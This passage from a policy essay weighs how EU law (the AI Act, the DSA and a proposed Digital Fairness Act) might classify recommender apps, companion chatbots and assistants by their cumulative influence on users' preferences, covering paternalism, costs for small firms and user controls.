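The loan scorer gets extra duties only under the graded test, because it controls access to credit. This doesn't justify treating it leniently, since its danger comes from individual decisions. The AI Act's high-risk tier already covers that danger, so methods for classifying cumulative influence have to supplement the existing tiers rather than replace them.

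The methods disagree about the video feed because they measure different things. The feed has a huge audience and the typical addictive features, so it falls under both the DSA and the bills. A capability threshold misses it because the software ranks other people's videos and can't make arguments itself. A class for repeated exposure would have to wait for better evidence, because the long experiments on feeds have mostly measured political attitudes, not whether people come to enjoy cruelty or betting.

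The companion chatbot, by contrast, is too small for the DSA's risk duties, but some of the most relevant evidence is about it. Kirk and colleagues found greater interest in AI companionship among people who used warm chatbots, but their emotional and social health was no worse. Whether this finding justifies a label depends on whether the greater interest counts as harm in itself.

General assistants are the hardest systems to classify because the same product may check someone's tax return and discuss their marriage. An assistant's duties under the DSA depend on whether it counts as a platform or a search engine, and its result on the graded test depends on which use the assessor has in mind. A company could offer separate settings for different uses, but what a user confides in one setting may still influence the assistant's answers in another.

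The music app probably avoids the DSA's risk duties if it plays a licensed catalogue and doesn't publish its users' recordings. A provisional tier would still include it at first, because it adapts to people who use it daily. If monitoring then found that most people who acquired new tastes were happy with how they acquired them, the app could move to a lower tier. That seems the right result for Jonas, but the app's provider would have had to pay for the monitoring.

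### Would the rules cover books and television?

The think tank ITIF (2026) objects that "compulsive" and "excessive" use are such broad terms that books and television could count as addictive too. It adds that social media addiction is not a recognised disorder, and that the European Commission cited no clinical evidence that the listed features cause addiction. These are good objections to the word "addictive". Much of what regulators call addiction may be strong interest or habit, and a law that doesn't distinguish these from addiction would give officials too much discretion.

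These objections do less to weaken the case for regulating cumulative influence. Lawmakers could drop the medical language and ask whether people use a service more than they planned to. The phone experiment by Allcott and colleagues measured something close to this without diagnosing anyone. If duties applied only to systems that adapt to each person's reactions, they would not cover books or ordinary television.

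A category based on cumulative influence would include personalised advertising and many language-learning apps. Lawmakers who want to exempt the apps would have to explain why the apps' influence is more acceptable than that of advertising, perhaps because learners choose the goal in advance.

The European Policy Centre's *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth* also reports that Apple, Google, TikTok and others told the European Commission that no new rules are needed because existing law already deals with these harms. They are partly right, since Article 25 of the DSA prohibits manipulative interfaces. But according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, the article applies only to online platforms and excludes practices that consumer or data protection law already covers. It therefore doesn't apply to a companion app that isn't a platform.

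### Paternalism

A more basic worry is that the state has no right to decide what adults should want. If a man enjoys his feed and would choose it again, officials who restrict it are replacing his judgement with theirs. The worry is serious because, as the case of Jonas shows, many shifts in taste are harmless or good, and there is no agreed test for identifying the harmful ones.

The strength of the objection that such rules are paternalistic depends on what the tier requires. A one-hour viewing cap overrides people's choices, which is easier to defend for a 13-year-old than for an adult. A duty to measure shifts in what people want and publish the results doesn't restrict what anyone watches. It could help people act on their own judgement, because they can't decide whether to accept an influence they don't know about.

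Even light duties can restrict people indirectly. A company that has to report every shift may respond by showing everyone more of what they already like. Jonas's app might then never suggest a jazz song, and preference lock-in would replace the influence the regulator was worried about. A better rule would count only shifts that users had said they didn't want or later regretted. It would still miss some harmful changes, including Viktor's if he no longer regrets anything, so a regulator would need a stricter standard for extreme cases like his.

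### Costs for small firms

Nannini warns that the documents, quality controls and monitoring required for high-risk systems may be affordable for large companies but keep smaller ones out of the market. Long trials make the problem worse. A 90-day trial costing $3.4 million comes to less than eight cents per user for a platform with 45 million users, but $34 per user for an app with 100,000, which may be more than the app earns from each of them.

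The DSA deals with this by placing more duties on larger platforms. Nannini points out that every online platform with a recommender must explain the main factors behind its recommendations, while only the largest must offer a version without profiling. But exempting small firms from all other duties would leave out some of the apps that affect their users most deeply.

One compromise would be to make required tests depend on total hours of use, the way REACH makes chemical tests depend on tonnage. A small app would begin with a few survey questions and move on to a proper trial only as its use grew. Small firms that build on the same model could also share a trial, as companies that register the same chemical share data. This would save a lot of money, but it works only if their products are similar enough for one result to apply to all of them.

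### Leaving it to users

Regulators would not need to classify recommendation systems if people could simply adjust their own feeds. User controls accommodate differences between people and let them keep the recommendations they like. They also work to some extent, as optional time limits did in the phone experiment.

Yet hardly anyone in that experiment had been using such a tool beforehand, so much depends on the default setting. Domínguez de Olazábal fears that companies will turn a legal right into a tiresome series of clicks, as they did with cookie banners. In the European Commission's consultation, 58% of the respondents who supported EU action on addictive design wanted such features to be off by default. Those respondents already favoured regulation, so we can't infer from this figure what most consumers want.

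Albert, Sax and Helberger (2026), in *Digital Fairness Act*, argue that addictive and manipulative designs follow predictably from business models that depend on engagement, and that companies have far more power and information than their users. A company can test thousands of versions of a settings page, while each user sees only one. A company that earns more when people leave personalisation on has a reason to keep the version that leads the fewest people to turn it off.

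Controls are also limited when the harm is a change in what people want. In the experiment on X, switching the algorithm off did not reverse its apparent effect on people's views, perhaps because they kept following the accounts it had led them to. People also use a control only if they want a different result. An off switch could help someone annoyed at losing an hour to videos every night, but Viktor now enjoys what his feed shows him, so he has no reason to press it.
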